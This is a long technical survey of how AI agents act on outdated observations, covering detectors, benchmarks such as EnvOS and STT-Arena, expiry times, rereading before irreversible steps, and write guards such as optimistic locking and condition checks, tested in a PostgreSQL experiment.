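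Out of 66 tasks, 12% is 8 tasks and 8% is 5. The detector's 14% catch rate on the agent's own plans also comes to about 8, so the combined test may have counted only the trajectories that the detector flagged. If so, the detector raised three fewer flags after the rewriting. Assuming every flag was correct, the number of vulnerable plans it missed would have gone from 47 to 48.

This is an inference, and another definition might also fit the numbers. Even on a more generous reading, the difference is three tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could produce. The 8% shouldn't be quoted as the risk that remains once all three defences are in place. The hand count of 53 vulnerable plans is a better guide to how many gaps an auditor would still find.

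### Detectors and audits from 2026

Later work improves on individual steps of the audit, although most of it has a different purpose.

The first step, marking the reads, is harder than it looks because an agent's context holds everything it has read so far. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that logs each agent's requests for shared data and uses the log to reconstruct what the agent had read when it tries to write. In the main test, requests within a single step accounted for only 26.1% of the data that agents referred to in that step. Keeping the log for the whole session raised this to 99.8% of what the agents reported using. But the agents overreported their use, with a language model judge rejecting 32% of the reported uses and a human annotator rejecting 49%. An auditor should therefore rely on logs of the whole session rather than the agent's own account of what it used.

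For the second step, deciding which reads an action depends on, Peng and colleagues use an experiment. They remove or change one stored record, keep everything else the same, and have the agent plan again. Write P(T, S) for the action the agent proposes for task T when it has the records S, and S′ for the same records with only r removed or changed. The action depends on r when

`P(T, S′) ≠ P(T, S)`

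In the meeting example, an auditor could mark 14:00 as busy and see whether the agent proposes another time. This test finds dependencies that no tool description mentions, but it requires an extra planning run for each record, and a model's plan may vary between runs even when the records are the same. The test suits an audit of past tasks better than a check just before an action, because each extra run then lengthens the gap between check and action.

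Peng and colleagues also audited 100 real sessions with coding agents. They used a model to identify 60 possible cases in which an agent had acted on an earlier fact despite evidence against it, with visible consequences. After a check of the cited turns and their order, 40 cases remained, involving failed tasks, user corrections or unsafe modifications. The audit relied on a model's annotations and mainly covered one family of agents, but unlike TOCTOU-Bench, it looked for consequences in real work.

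The third step asks whether a change would matter. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, searches recorded sessions for changes that actually happened. The detector flags a case when agent A reads a value, agent B writes a different one, and A then completes its own write:

`A reads < B writes < A writes`

It flagged none of 600 public traces of multi-agent systems. Few of those traces had agents reading and writing the same data, so the zero reflects how developers built the systems and doesn't show that agents handle changes to shared data well. It flagged 90 of 600 new sessions based on six common templates, all from the only template in which agents shared an editable workspace.

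Khan then took flagged cases from other test sessions and had the agent decide again with the current value. The result depended on the agent's job. A reviewer assessing a document changed its decision in all 43 cases, an engineer resolving a support ticket in 18 of 33, and an editor writing a definition in none of 100. In all these cases, the agent had read a field before anyone filled it in. In a separate test with out-of-date values, 150 of 200 decisions changed. An auditor can replay a sample of flagged cases to find out how much the flag matters for a particular agent.

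*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach by checking a coding agent's commands before they run. It parses each proposed command, lists the conditions the command needs, such as a file that must exist or a module that must be available, and tests them against the live workspace. On 2,508 expert-labelled actions, 94% of its flags were correct, and its combined score for precision and coverage implies that it caught about 72% of the invalid actions. The best language model judge did worse and took a median of 17.73 seconds, against 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. Running such a judge between the read and the action would make Lilienthal and Hong's 1.70-second window more than ten times as long.

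StateMirror looks for false assumptions of any kind, including assumptions about files that never existed, so its scores don't measure how well it finds facts that have changed. It also tests only whether a command can run, which doesn't show that the command is still the right one. If a colleague edits a file after the agent reads it, the file still exists and every condition StateMirror checks still holds, but the agent's command overwrites the edit.

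## Keeping observations current in long tasks

An agent that works for an hour acts on facts it read at many points during that hour. Some of those facts will have changed by the time the agent uses them, usually because someone has done ordinary work, such as moving an appointment or updating a spending limit.

### How observations go out of date

Often the agent reads a fact too early. If it reads a value at step 3 and needs it at step 60, the context still shows the value from step 3. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of why agents fail on long tasks, gives screen contents, database layouts and metrics as examples of facts that go stale this way. Reading the value again doesn't always solve the problem, because the context then contains both values and the model may use the older one. Models also use material in the middle of a long context less effectively. *Masking Stale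 Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) notes that this gets worse in search tasks with dozens of tool calls.

Software often summarizes a long history so that it fits in the context, and the summary can omit when a fact was observed. For example, "the 14:00 slot was free at 9:05" can become "the 14:00 slot is free".

Agents also save facts for later sessions, and a memory store that never deletes anything ends up with several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 facts about real people and organisations, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A standard similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time, because old and new statements match the question about equally well. Memory software meant to tidy the store can also introduce errors. In one release of the memory system Mem0, an update could give a record a current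 identifier but leave the outdated text in place.

A value can also be out of date when the agent first reads it if it comes from a lagging database replica or a cache. Zheng and colleagues' test system, for example, includes a permissions cache that refreshes only occasionally. If the agent reads such a source again, it may get the same outdated value with a new read time, which makes the value look current.

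A plan can fail when the list it was based on has grown, even if every value the agent read is still correct. In the cluster incident that Lyu and colleagues recorded, one agent had to repair every deployment (a running service and its settings) that used a faulty software image. It listed the deployments and found three to fix. About two seconds before it repaired them, a second agent created a fourth, copying the image from one of the three. The first agent could not have found the fourth by rereading the three it knew about; it had to list the deployments again. It did so at the end and saw the new deployment, but judged it to be outside its task.

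### How the risk grows with time

For a fact that changes at random once an hour on average, like the ticket price in the first section, the chance of a change within t hours is `1 − e^(−t)`. In a long task, an agent usually relies on many such facts. If it read n independent ones t hours ago, the chance that at least one has changed is

`1 − e^(−nt)`

| Age of the reads | One fact | At least one of twenty facts |
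|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.06% | 1.1% |
| 10 minutes | 15% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 86% | Almost 100% |

After ten minutes, any single fact is probably still right, but on average three of the twenty are wrong. There is a 96% chance that at least one has changed. If only one change in ten would make the pending action wrong, the chance of a harmful change is 28%.

These figures are illustrative and assume that changes arrive at random, as they did in the timed tests by Zheng and colleagues. Real changes often come together, for example when a new release updates many settings at once. When facts change together, it is less likely that any of them has changed, but if one has, much of what the agent knows is more likely to be wrong. The calculation fails completely when someone chooses the moment of change, as the attackers in the file-system races did.

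### Tests that change the world during the task

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) measures stale observations most directly. It uses a simulated workplace in which a value changes only after the application has shown it to the agent. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment using mail, a calendar and a booking portal. The portal shows a session's location, which changes without notice when the agent starts to book. The page with the correct location stays available throughout.

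Kadu and colleagues varied what the agent saw just before confirming. It saw nothing extra, a reminder to verify with a link to the page, or the same reminder and link along with the current location. In a second task, the agent approves an insurance claim after the policy's reimbursement limit has changed. The correct amount is

`min(claimed − deductible, current limit)`

Here the agent saw either nothing extra or the current policy, which gave the new limit but not the answer.

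| Task | Model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

The reminder did little in the clinic task because the agent followed the link in only one of 16 runs. Showing the agent the location removed the need to look it up. This difference remained significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all twelve of their main statistical tests. Sonnet's gain on the insurance task was no longer significant after the same correction, and Gemini's was not significant even before it.

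Opus failed every clinic booking without help but reread the policy in all ten insurance claims. The wording of the tasks may partly explain this, since the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval and the clinic instructions contained nothing similar. It can't be the only reason, because Sonnet received the same insurance instructions and reread the policy in only one of ten runs. Operators therefore can't assume that a model that rechecks in one workflow will recheck in another.

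The samples are small, with one run per condition, and the relevant value changed in every run in the table, so the failure rates don't show how often an agent would fail in a real office. Kadu and colleagues also found 11 defects in their own test system, seven of which had affected runs they had already scored. Anyone relying on a benchmark like this should check that it confirms the order of events, since a run in which the value changes before the agent reads it doesn't test how the agent handles an outdated observation.

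Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, tested a broader skill. Their 227 tasks begin normally, and then an event such as a price change or a blocked route makes the original plan fail. The agent has to notice, make a new plan and carry it out, or report that the task has become impossible. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the models tested, passing 35.39% of the tasks, though newer models have since replaced it. When Hui and colleagues removed the events, all four models they compared did better and the ranking changed substantially, so a good score in an unchanging environment was a poor guide to which model would cope best with change.

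Hui and colleagues describe acting on an outdated state as a dominant cause of failure. In these cases, the model kept calling the same tools with similar inputs instead of checking what had changed. They don't say what share of failures this caused. Other runs failed because the model misread the cause of an error or never checked its repair. The 35% is therefore a score for recovery as a whole, not a rate of stale observations.

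Old context may make it harder for an agent to recover. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) adapted STT-Arena tasks so that the user's goal changed partway through. GPT-5 passed 11% of these tasks with its full message history, and 52% when the environment's state carried over but the model saw only a list of what was done and what remained. Because the change was to the goal rather than the environment, this is indirect evidence for clearing out old observations.

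Saved memories can also go out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle this in 400 scenarios. A user mentions cycling to work every day, for instance, and months later mentions a broken leg, but never says that the cycling has stopped. Chao and colleagues asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that assumed it did, and asked for help that depended on the new situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 55.2% overall. When the new statement concerned the same fact as the old one, it recognised that the old fact was outdated in 92% of cases but rejected the false assumption in only 30%.

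This matters for agents because users often build old facts into their requests. Someone who asks an agent to "email Dana that the 14:00 meeting is confirmed" assumes the meeting is still at 14:00. In the tests, the newer evidence was available, and the models mainly failed to use it. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions containing a false assumption, but the agent still failed 99% of the questions where it had that evidence. However, STALE concerns facts about people's lives, whereas an agent that has just reread a database record usually faces a plainer contradiction.

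Other benchmarks with changing or unreliable environments provide less evidence about stale observations:

- *Gaia2* (2026) has environments that change independently of the agent, but also tests deadlines, ambiguous requests and collaboration.
- *ClawMark* (2026) spreads office work over several simulated days and changes the environment between turns, but combines this with the demands of interpreting several kinds of media.
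- *When Tools Fail* (2026) introduces ToolMaze, which tests recovery from broken tools and misleading outputs. Such an output can be wrong from the start, whereas a stale observation was once true.
- Researchers disagree about how to classify τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents. Hui and colleagues call its environment static, while Zheng and colleagues group it with benchmarks in which another actor or the clock can change shared state.

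### Whether models notice that time has passed

An agent could avoid many of these errors by recognizing when a fact is too old to trust. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. They wrote conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, then varied the time before the user's last question. At least five people judged whether the agent in each version should look again or answer from what it had. The researchers scored models on the 3,016 versions where these judges clearly agreed. A model's score was the average of how often it looked again when it should and how often it refrained when it should, so guessing would score 50%.

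The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models made more tool calls when they had timestamps, including in cases where people thought a new lookup was unnecessary. Models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they were using the number of turns as a rough substitute for elapsed time. The Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning quoted a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

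Neither telling the models how much time had passed nor giving them a general instruction to be aware of it helped much. Detailed rules with examples helped some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. Further training on human preferences produced large gains, but Cheng and colleagues tried this only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. All these models are now old, and no real value changed in the tests, so the scores measure agreement with people's judgement.

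Dates were much more useful in Murshed's memory test. One set-up put the current statement first and older versions below it. Adding the year to each statement raised the model Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy from 32.7% to 98.3%. GLM-4.6 improved from 68.4% to 95.7%.

The two results probably differ because the models had to make different decisions. Murshed's models only had to choose the latest of several recorded values. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, the model might have only one recorded value and had to judge whether it was too old. That depends on how quickly that kind of fact changes, which a timestamp doesn't show.

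### What an operator can do

**Stamping each read** with its time adds the least overhead of any measure, only a few words per tool result, and Murshed's results show that it helps a model choose between versions. The software has to preserve the stamp when it summarises the history or saves a memory. It also has to record when the source last confirmed the value, because the time of the tool call is misleading if the value came from an old cache. Some memory products make this difficult. Mem0 returns no such date, and Graphiti returns one but ignores it in its default search.

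Deleting outdated versions also worked in Murshed's test, where Qwen was correct 98.3% of the time even without dates. But the software must detect when two statements concern the same fact. When later statements shortened names, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard", a common matching method returned the current value first only 51% of the time, down from 86%. A wrong match can also delete a fact that is still true.

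**An expiry time** turns age into a rule that ordinary code can enforce, so the model doesn't have to judge it. Cheng and colleagues sorted their scenarios by how quickly the facts change, which gives a starting point. If a fact changes λ times per unit of time on average, and the operator accepts a chance p that it has changed, the longest acceptable age is

`−ln(1 − p) / λ`

The rates in this table are assumptions, and p is 1%:

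| Type of fact | Examples | Assumed average rate | Longest acceptable age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing | Share prices, auction bids | Once a minute | 0.6 seconds |
| Moderate | Bookings, forecasts | Once a day | 14 minutes |
| Slow-changing | Regulations, published specifications | Once a year | 3.7 days |

An action that depends on twenty facts of the same type needs an age limit about twenty times shorter than one that depends on a single fact, to keep the overall risk at 1%. Expiry stops being useful for facts that change as fast as the share price in the first row, which would expire before the model finished a single reasoning step. Such facts need a check built into the write itself, which the next section explains.

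Expiry times require extra reads and an estimate of how often each fact changes. The software can limit the reads by checking a fact's age only when an action depends on it, instead of refreshing every fact on a schedule. None of these studies tested expiry times on a working agent, so logs of how often each record changes are a better basis for setting them than the table.

**Rereading before an irreversible step** has the most direct support. In the clinic test, success rose from 2 of 16 to 15 of 16 when the software fetched the current location itself instead of reminding the agent to look. The reread has to go to the original source and repeat any search or listing behind the plan, since rereading the old items won't reveal a new one. The data can still change in the short time between the reread and the action taking effect.

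Rereading everything can use up the time needed for the task. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, gave an agent running on GPT-4o mini a limited number of steps in simulated worlds, and each reread used one. Their method gave each fact a priority score:

`priority = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + age + the model's uncertainty`

The agent reread the fact with the highest score if that score passed a threshold. In a world of tools that depend on one another, 43.1% of the agent's stored facts were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when it reread at regular intervals. In worlds of rooms, objects and routes, the gain was smaller, from 30.3% to 34.1%.

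In the tool world, removing importance from the score lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and removing relevance lowered it by 12.1, but removing age lowered it by only 2.6. An operator with a limited budget should therefore first work out which facts the next action depends on. Removing the model's uncertainty raised accuracy to 48.8% but reduced the share of tasks completed from 20.5% to 8.2%. More accurate information doesn't help if the agent has too few steps left to use it. These results come from one small, old model in artificial worlds, so the ranking of the parts is more useful than the exact numbers.

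There is more time to check memories that an agent saves for later tasks. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes a separate agent that runs after a task ends and uses read-only tools to check uncertain records against the live system. These checks don't use up the first agent's steps, but the system can change again before the next task, so an agent still needs to reread important facts when it uses them.

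With **push notices**, the system notifies the agent when something it has read changes. This avoids repeated reads of facts that stay the same, but the system must record what each agent has read and detect changes from every source, including people who edit the data directly. The model also has to decide whether each change matters, and twenty facts that each change once an hour would produce a notice every three minutes on average. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, agents notified of other agents' changes misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials.

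The clinic results suggest that a notice should include the new value, since the agent rarely followed a link to find it. But even a good notice won't reach a model that is already generating a tool call until its next turn, by which time the action may have gone through. The software therefore has to hold back any pending action that depends on the changed fact.

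## Making a write depend on the state it was based on

The most reliable place to stop an outdated action is at the write, because the system that stores the record can compare the state the agent relied on with the current state. This check can be too loose and let harmful changes through, or too strict and block actions that were still right. Zheng and colleagues measured both errors for several methods. They first released their study in September 2026 with a simulator called ShiftGuard, and have since added tests on the PostgreSQL database.

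### Six ways to write

In one example, an agent has to promote a snapshot, which means putting a saved copy of a dataset into official use. The agent reads the snapshot's record at version 17. The version number rises whenever anyone changes the record. According to the record, the snapshot passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy allows promotion, and the data is intact.

Before the promotion goes through, one of three things happens:

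- A validation fails, which moves the record to version 18.
- An auditor adds a note, which also moves the record to version 18.
- A monitoring program writes a note in a separate table, which leaves the record at version 17.

Only the failed validation makes the promotion wrong.

If the agent's software writes directly, it promotes the snapshot in all three cases. If it rechecks first, it reads the record again, tests it in ordinary code and then sends the same unconditional write. The recheck catches a validation that failed before the second read but misses one that fails after it.

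The next three methods attach a test to the write, and the database performs the test and the change in a single statement. A global guard tests a counter that is meant to rise with every change anywhere in the system, so it stops the promotion in all three cases. A version guard adds `version = 17`, so it ignores the monitoring note but still stops the promotion after the audit note. A condition guard lists the facts that make promotion safe:

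`validation = passed and promoted = false and policy = allowed and integrity = ok`

The audit note changes none of these facts, so the promotion goes ahead, but the failed validation changes the first, so the database rejects the write.

A program can also group the read, the test and the write into one database transaction. In a serializable transaction, the database makes the program start again if another write has interfered. A row lock makes other writers wait from when the program reads the record until it has finished. Both methods let the program use tests that are too complicated for a single statement. Zheng and colleagues started their transactions after the agent had finished thinking, so the transactions usually lasted less than a millisecond. This avoids the long waits that occur when an agent holds a lock while reasoning, especially if several agents share the same records.

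| Method | Validation fails | Audit note | Monitoring note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write | Promotes | Promotes | Promotes |
| Recheck, then write | Stops only if the second read comes later | Promotes | Promotes |
| Global guard | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Version guard | Stops | Stops | Promotes |
| Condition guard | Stops | Promotes | Promotes |
| Transaction or row lock that tests the same conditions | Stops | Promotes | Promotes |

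### Optimistic locking in existing software

The version guard is the usual form of optimistic locking. Nobody holds a lock while reading or deciding, and the system refuses a write if the record has changed since the writer read it. The method is called optimistic because it assumes such conflicts will be rare.

HTTP has this built in. A server can send an entity tag, or ETag, with a page or record to identify its current version. A client that wants to change the record sends the tag back in an If-Match header, and the server makes the change only if the tag is still current. Fielding, who edited the 2014 version of the standard, says the purpose is to prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work. If the tags differ, the server replies with error code 412. According to the reference site http.dev, retrying with the old tag will fail every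 time, so the client has to fetch the record again and reconsider its change.

A similar header, `If-None-Match: *`, makes the server create a record only if none exists at that address, much like the Unix call that creates a file only if the name is free.

These headers protect an agent only if the server supports them. Under the standard, a server "MUST" evaluate If-Match before it acts. When a Microsoft engineer asked on the HTTP working group's mailing list whether this meant "must, if the server decides to handle If-Match", Thomson (2025) agreed. A server that doesn't support the header may ignore it and make the change, so the agent's request looks protected when it isn't. An operator can check for support by attempting a write to a test record with an outdated tag and confirming that the server refuses it.

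A server can also reject any write that has no If-Match header. The API standard of GIG Cymru, the Welsh national health service, requires servers to do this with the status code 428. This protects against clients that omit the check, including agents whose tools never request a tag.

Kubernetes, which many companies use to run services on clusters of servers, has a field called resourceVersion for the same purpose. Kubernetes can reject an update from a client whose copy of an object is out of date, according to Codemia, a site for software engineers. The documentation of Gardener, a project that manages Kubernetes clusters, explains that a client can make several writes in a row without rereading the object if it keeps the new version from the server's reply to each write. An agent's software should do this too, or the version guard will block the agent's second write because the first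 one changed the object's version.

The version number sent with a write has to belong to the content on which the agent or its code based the decision, so the software should not update the stored version number in every case. Suppose a library responds to a refusal by fetching version 18 and resending the agent's old write with the new number. The guard then accepts the write, even though the agent based its decision on version 17.

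Optimistic locking also requires many retries when the window is long. Suppose people change a record every ten minutes on average, at random moments. An agent that reads the record at the start of a 45-minute turn and writes at the end will hit a conflict 99% of the time. If it repeated the whole turn after each refusal, it would need 90 attempts on average. A version guard on such a record is still safe, but it is of little use unless the agent rereads the record shortly before writing.

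### How a coding agent's edit guard changed

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used both kinds of guard. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, versions before 2.1.208 refused any edit to a file that had changed on disk since the agent last read it, which is a version guard that treats the whole file as the record.

The current rule is closer to a condition guard. An edit specifies the old text and its replacement. If the file has changed, the tool still applies the edit as long as the old text appears verbatim and only once in the current file, or more than once if the agent asks to replace every occurrence. Otherwise the agent has to read the file again. A colleague who corrects a comment at the top of a file therefore no longer blocks the agent's edit at the bottom.

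But the condition covers only the text that the edit replaces. If the agent adds a call with two arguments to a function that a colleague has just changed to take three, the old text still matches and the tool applies the broken edit. Anthropic partly addresses this by having the tool report that the file contains other changes, so that the agent rereads it before making edits that depend on the surrounding content. The report arrives after the edit, which is usually acceptable for source code because a developer can undo the edit, but would be unsafe for a payment.

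The text match protects only targeted edits. A separate tool overwrites whole files, and Anthropic lets its newer models use it on files they haven't read in that session if reading them wouldn't need a permission prompt. A guard then has no earlier read to compare the file with. The documentation also doesn't describe the comparison and the save as one atomic step, so another program might change a file between them.

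### What the PostgreSQL experiment found

Zheng and colleagues tested 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting a role. Each had a list of conditions like the one for the snapshot. They ran every operation in 11 situations: one with no change, five with a harmful change and five with a harmless one. They repeated each combination 20 times, which gives 3,520 decisions for each method.

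For each method, they also timed a second program's change for the worst possible moment, such as between a recheck's second read and its write. They then used a separate checker to determine from the data stored in the database whether each write had been safe.

| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Needless blocks, share of harmless changes | Safe completions, share of all decisions | Median time |
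|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Recheck, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

The 45.5% is five situations out of eleven. Every harmful change got past the direct write and the recheck, so the figure depends on how many harmful changes the experiment contained. The version guard's 80% also comes from the design, because four of the five harmless changes altered the agent's own record and one altered something else. An operator who wants to predict needless blocks has to find out how often people make harmless changes to the records in question.

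The serializable transaction took longest, partly because it had to restart every time the other program changed the record, but its median time was still under a millisecond. These times come from a database on the same machine, and a remote service would add network delays to every method.

### How the study counted safe completions

The safe completions are easy to misread, because Zheng and colleagues counted a decision as a success whenever the record ended up in a valid state, even if the other program had put it there. For example, if an agent tries to restart a failed job that a colleague has just restarted, the guard blocks the second restart, but the trial still counts as a safe completion because the job is running.

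This is reasonable from the user's point of view, since the work is done. It doesn't measure how much work the guard let the agent do, however. The detailed results show that the global, version and condition guards each blocked all 1,600 harmful changes, and that each received credit for 43.8% of them, or 700 decisions. Without those, the figures look different:

| Method | Safe completions as reported | Safe completions by the agent's own write |
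|---|---|---|
| Global guard | 29.0% | 9.1% |
| Version guard | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Condition guard | 74.4% | 54.5% |
| Direct write | 54.5% | 54.5% |

On this count, the condition guard let through three times as many safe writes as the version guard. It let through as many as the direct write, so its protection prevented no useful work in these trials.

The row lock's 89.8% isn't directly comparable with the other results. Once the agent's program held the lock, the other program couldn't make its change in the window. It timed out after 250 milliseconds and made the change after the agent had finished, and the experiment recorded the change as having missed its window. The lock postponed the conflict but was no better than the condition guard at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones.

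### Forced and random timing

In another set of tests, Zheng and colleagues let the changes arrive at random. Four agents made 100 attempts each in every configuration, pausing for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds to simulate thinking. Meanwhile, 1, 4 or 16 other programs each made about 20 changes per second to recently created records.

Direct writes still did badly, with 66.0% unsafe in the worst configuration (16 programs, the longer pause and mostly harmful changes). The version and condition guards had no unsafe writes. The recheck had let through every harmful change in the forced tests, but here its worst result was one unsafe write in 400 attempts, or 0.2%.

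The size of the gap explains the difference. In the configuration where direct writes did worst, somebody changed the agent's record during the window in 74% of those attempts. Over a pause of 0.3 seconds, this corresponds to about 4.5 changes per second to each record. If a recheck leaves about 0.2 milliseconds between its read and its write, the chance of a change in that gap is

`1 − e^(−4.5 × 0.0002) ≈ 0.1%`

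or about one in a thousand. So a run of 400 attempts will usually show no failure, and most of the configurations didn't.

A gap this small is only possible when the database is close by. If an agent rechecks through a web service and its write arrives a tenth of a second later, the same rate of change gives a 36% chance that the record changes in between. Few real records change several times a second, so the risk is usually much lower. Whether a recheck is good enough against accidents therefore depends on the length of the gap and how often the record changes, both of which an operator can measure.

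Testing with random timing estimates how often ordinary activity will cause a failure. Testing with forced timing shows whether a failure is possible at all, and it is the relevant test when someone may choose the moment of the change, as the attackers in the file-system races did. An agent that passes a week of heavy load testing may still have an open gap. To find it, a tester can use a simulated service that changes the record after answering the agent's last read and before accepting its write. One such trial for each operation is more informative than thousands with random timing.

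The strict guards also performed poorly under random timing. With 16 programs and the longer pause, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless and 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, the condition guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the global guard 3.5%. Even with one other program and the shorter pause, the global guard blocked more than 90% of attempts, although the agent's own record changed in fewer than 1%, because unrelated writes by other agents kept changing the counter.

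### What not to leave to the model

A version guard needs the version number that the agent saw. Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of supplying it on 3,456 proposals from three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B). Either the model wrote the expected version into its proposal, or the surrounding software recorded the version when it served the read.

When the model supplied the version number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software kept it. The errors came from models that miscopied the number. For example, a model might read version 17 but write 18 in its proposal. If a failed validation then moves the record to 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the promotion. Phi-4-mini miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. The Qwen and Gemma models copied it much more reliably, with at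 most 1.1% of decisions unsafe.

A more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes, and the two larger models in the study, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, were among those with rates at or below 1.1%. But there is little reason to accept even that rate, since ordinary code can easily store the version number with the data it reads. If a tool requires an `expected_version`, the software should fill in that field instead of the model.

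The models' stated confidence was no use for telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Each proposal came with the model's own estimate of how sure it was, and 87% of proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence bands. The AUC was between 0.41 and 0.57 for the three models, and 0.49 and 0.53 for the two larger ones, where 0.5 is guessing. This is probably because the model based its confidence on a record that looked fine and did not show the fact that made the action unsafe. An operator who sends only low-confidence actions to a person for review would therefore catch few of these errors.

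These were all open models compressed to run on modest hardware, and the main PostgreSQL trials used scripted proposals with no model. This matters little for the guards, because the database applies the same test whoever proposes the write. The artificial set of 16 operations is a greater limitation. The same group wrote both the guards and the checker for these operations, so a requirement the group overlooked could be missing from both.

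### What the stated conditions leave out

A condition guard protects only against the changes that its author thought of. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that they had deliberately left out of the stated conditions, with 20 trials each, and the condition guard let through every one:

| Operation | Change after the agent's read | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a snapshot | Someone promotes a newer one | Stops | Allows |
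| Grant a role | The approval expires | Stops | Allows |
| Replace a leaked credential | Another replacement begins | Stops | Allows |
| Delete an unused file | A job starts to use it | Allows | Allows |
| Add workers to a busy job | The quota runs out | Allows | Allows |

The version guard did better here because it works without anyone specifying which facts matter. It stopped the three hazards that changed the agent's own record but missed the two that appeared in other tables. The global guard missed the same two because it detects changes only in places that someone has connected to its counter, and those tables weren't connected.

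In the experiment, another program marked the approval as expired, which changed the record's version. If an approval instead reaches its end date without anything updating the record, the version stays the same and a version guard would let the grant through. Only a condition that compares the end date with the current time would stop it.

#### Mistakes in the list

Conditions can also be missing by accident. The researchers removed conditions from the list one at a time and repeated the forced tests. Without the policy condition, the guard missed every policy change. Without the record-status condition, it missed 81% of cases where the agent had read an outdated status. Reading the policy from a cache that refreshed only occasionally was as bad as not checking the policy at all.

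None of these faulty guards blocked a harmless change, so an operator would have no complaints to investigate. Removing conditions one at a time can also fail to reveal problems. When the researchers removed only the test for intact data, no unsafe writes got through, because the test for work already done caught the same cases. Without both tests, 25% of the partly completed operations led to unsafe writes. An operator should test the guard with a harmful change for each condition on the list and look for harmful changes that no condition covers.

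#### Facts in another table

Zheng and colleagues repaired one of the five hazards, in which a job starts to use a file just before the agent deletes it. The obvious repair, a condition that no job refers to the file, stopped all 100 deletions when the job's reference was already in the database. But when the job was still saving its reference as the deletion began, all 100 deletions went through, because the database evaluated the condition on a snapshot from before the reference became visible.

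A shared lock closed this gap by making both the job and the agent's deletion lock the file's record before doing anything else. If the job locked it first, the deletion waited, then ran a new statement to check for references to the file, and stopped when it found one. None of the 100 overlapping deletions went through. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds to a deletion that took 2.1 milliseconds.

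The repair works only if every program that adds references takes the same lock. If one program skips it, that program can again add references between the test and the deletion. The agent's developer often can't enforce this, because another team or company may own those programs. The problem is even harder when the fact being checked is stored in a different system, as with the separate authorization service the study also tested.

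#### Conditions that lapse and return

A condition can also become false and then true again. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) examines this in factory control, with an example command that is valid while a production line is running and the pressure in a press is below 250. If the line pauses and restarts while the command is waiting, a condition guard that checks only the current state releases the command because the line is running again.

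A write is often still correct when a condition stopped holding and then held again. A price that rose to $700 and fell back to $500 is still within a $600 limit. But if workers stopped the line to adjust the press, the decision may rest on a set-up that no longer exists. The study solves this with a counter that rises only when one of the conditions changes between true and false. A pause raises the counter but a pressure change from 200 to 210 doesn't, so the guard catches the interruption without reacting to every new reading. The counter covers only changes made before the check, so a later change or the passing of a deadline can still make the command wrong.

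### Rechecking only the conditions a change affects

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, describe a system called ATR that combines version numbers with conditions. (They are a different group from the one that built CoAgent.) Their example is an agent that proposes a refund of £80 for a defective item and then waits for approval. Its refund limit is £100. ATR records which facts support the refund, along with a condition for each that ordinary code can test. A new version number prompts ATR to test the affected conditions, and the result determines what happens to the pending refund:

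| Change while the refund waits | What ATR does |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Updates the name and keeps the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | Keeps the refund |
| Someone corrects the record to show no defect | Sends the agent back to plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Blocks the refund |

A guard that reports which condition failed gives the agent more guidance than one that only allows or refuses the write, and the agent needs this information to respond well to a refusal. If the defect flag was corrected, the agent should reconsider the customer's request, whereas a lower limit means that it no longer has the authority to pay.

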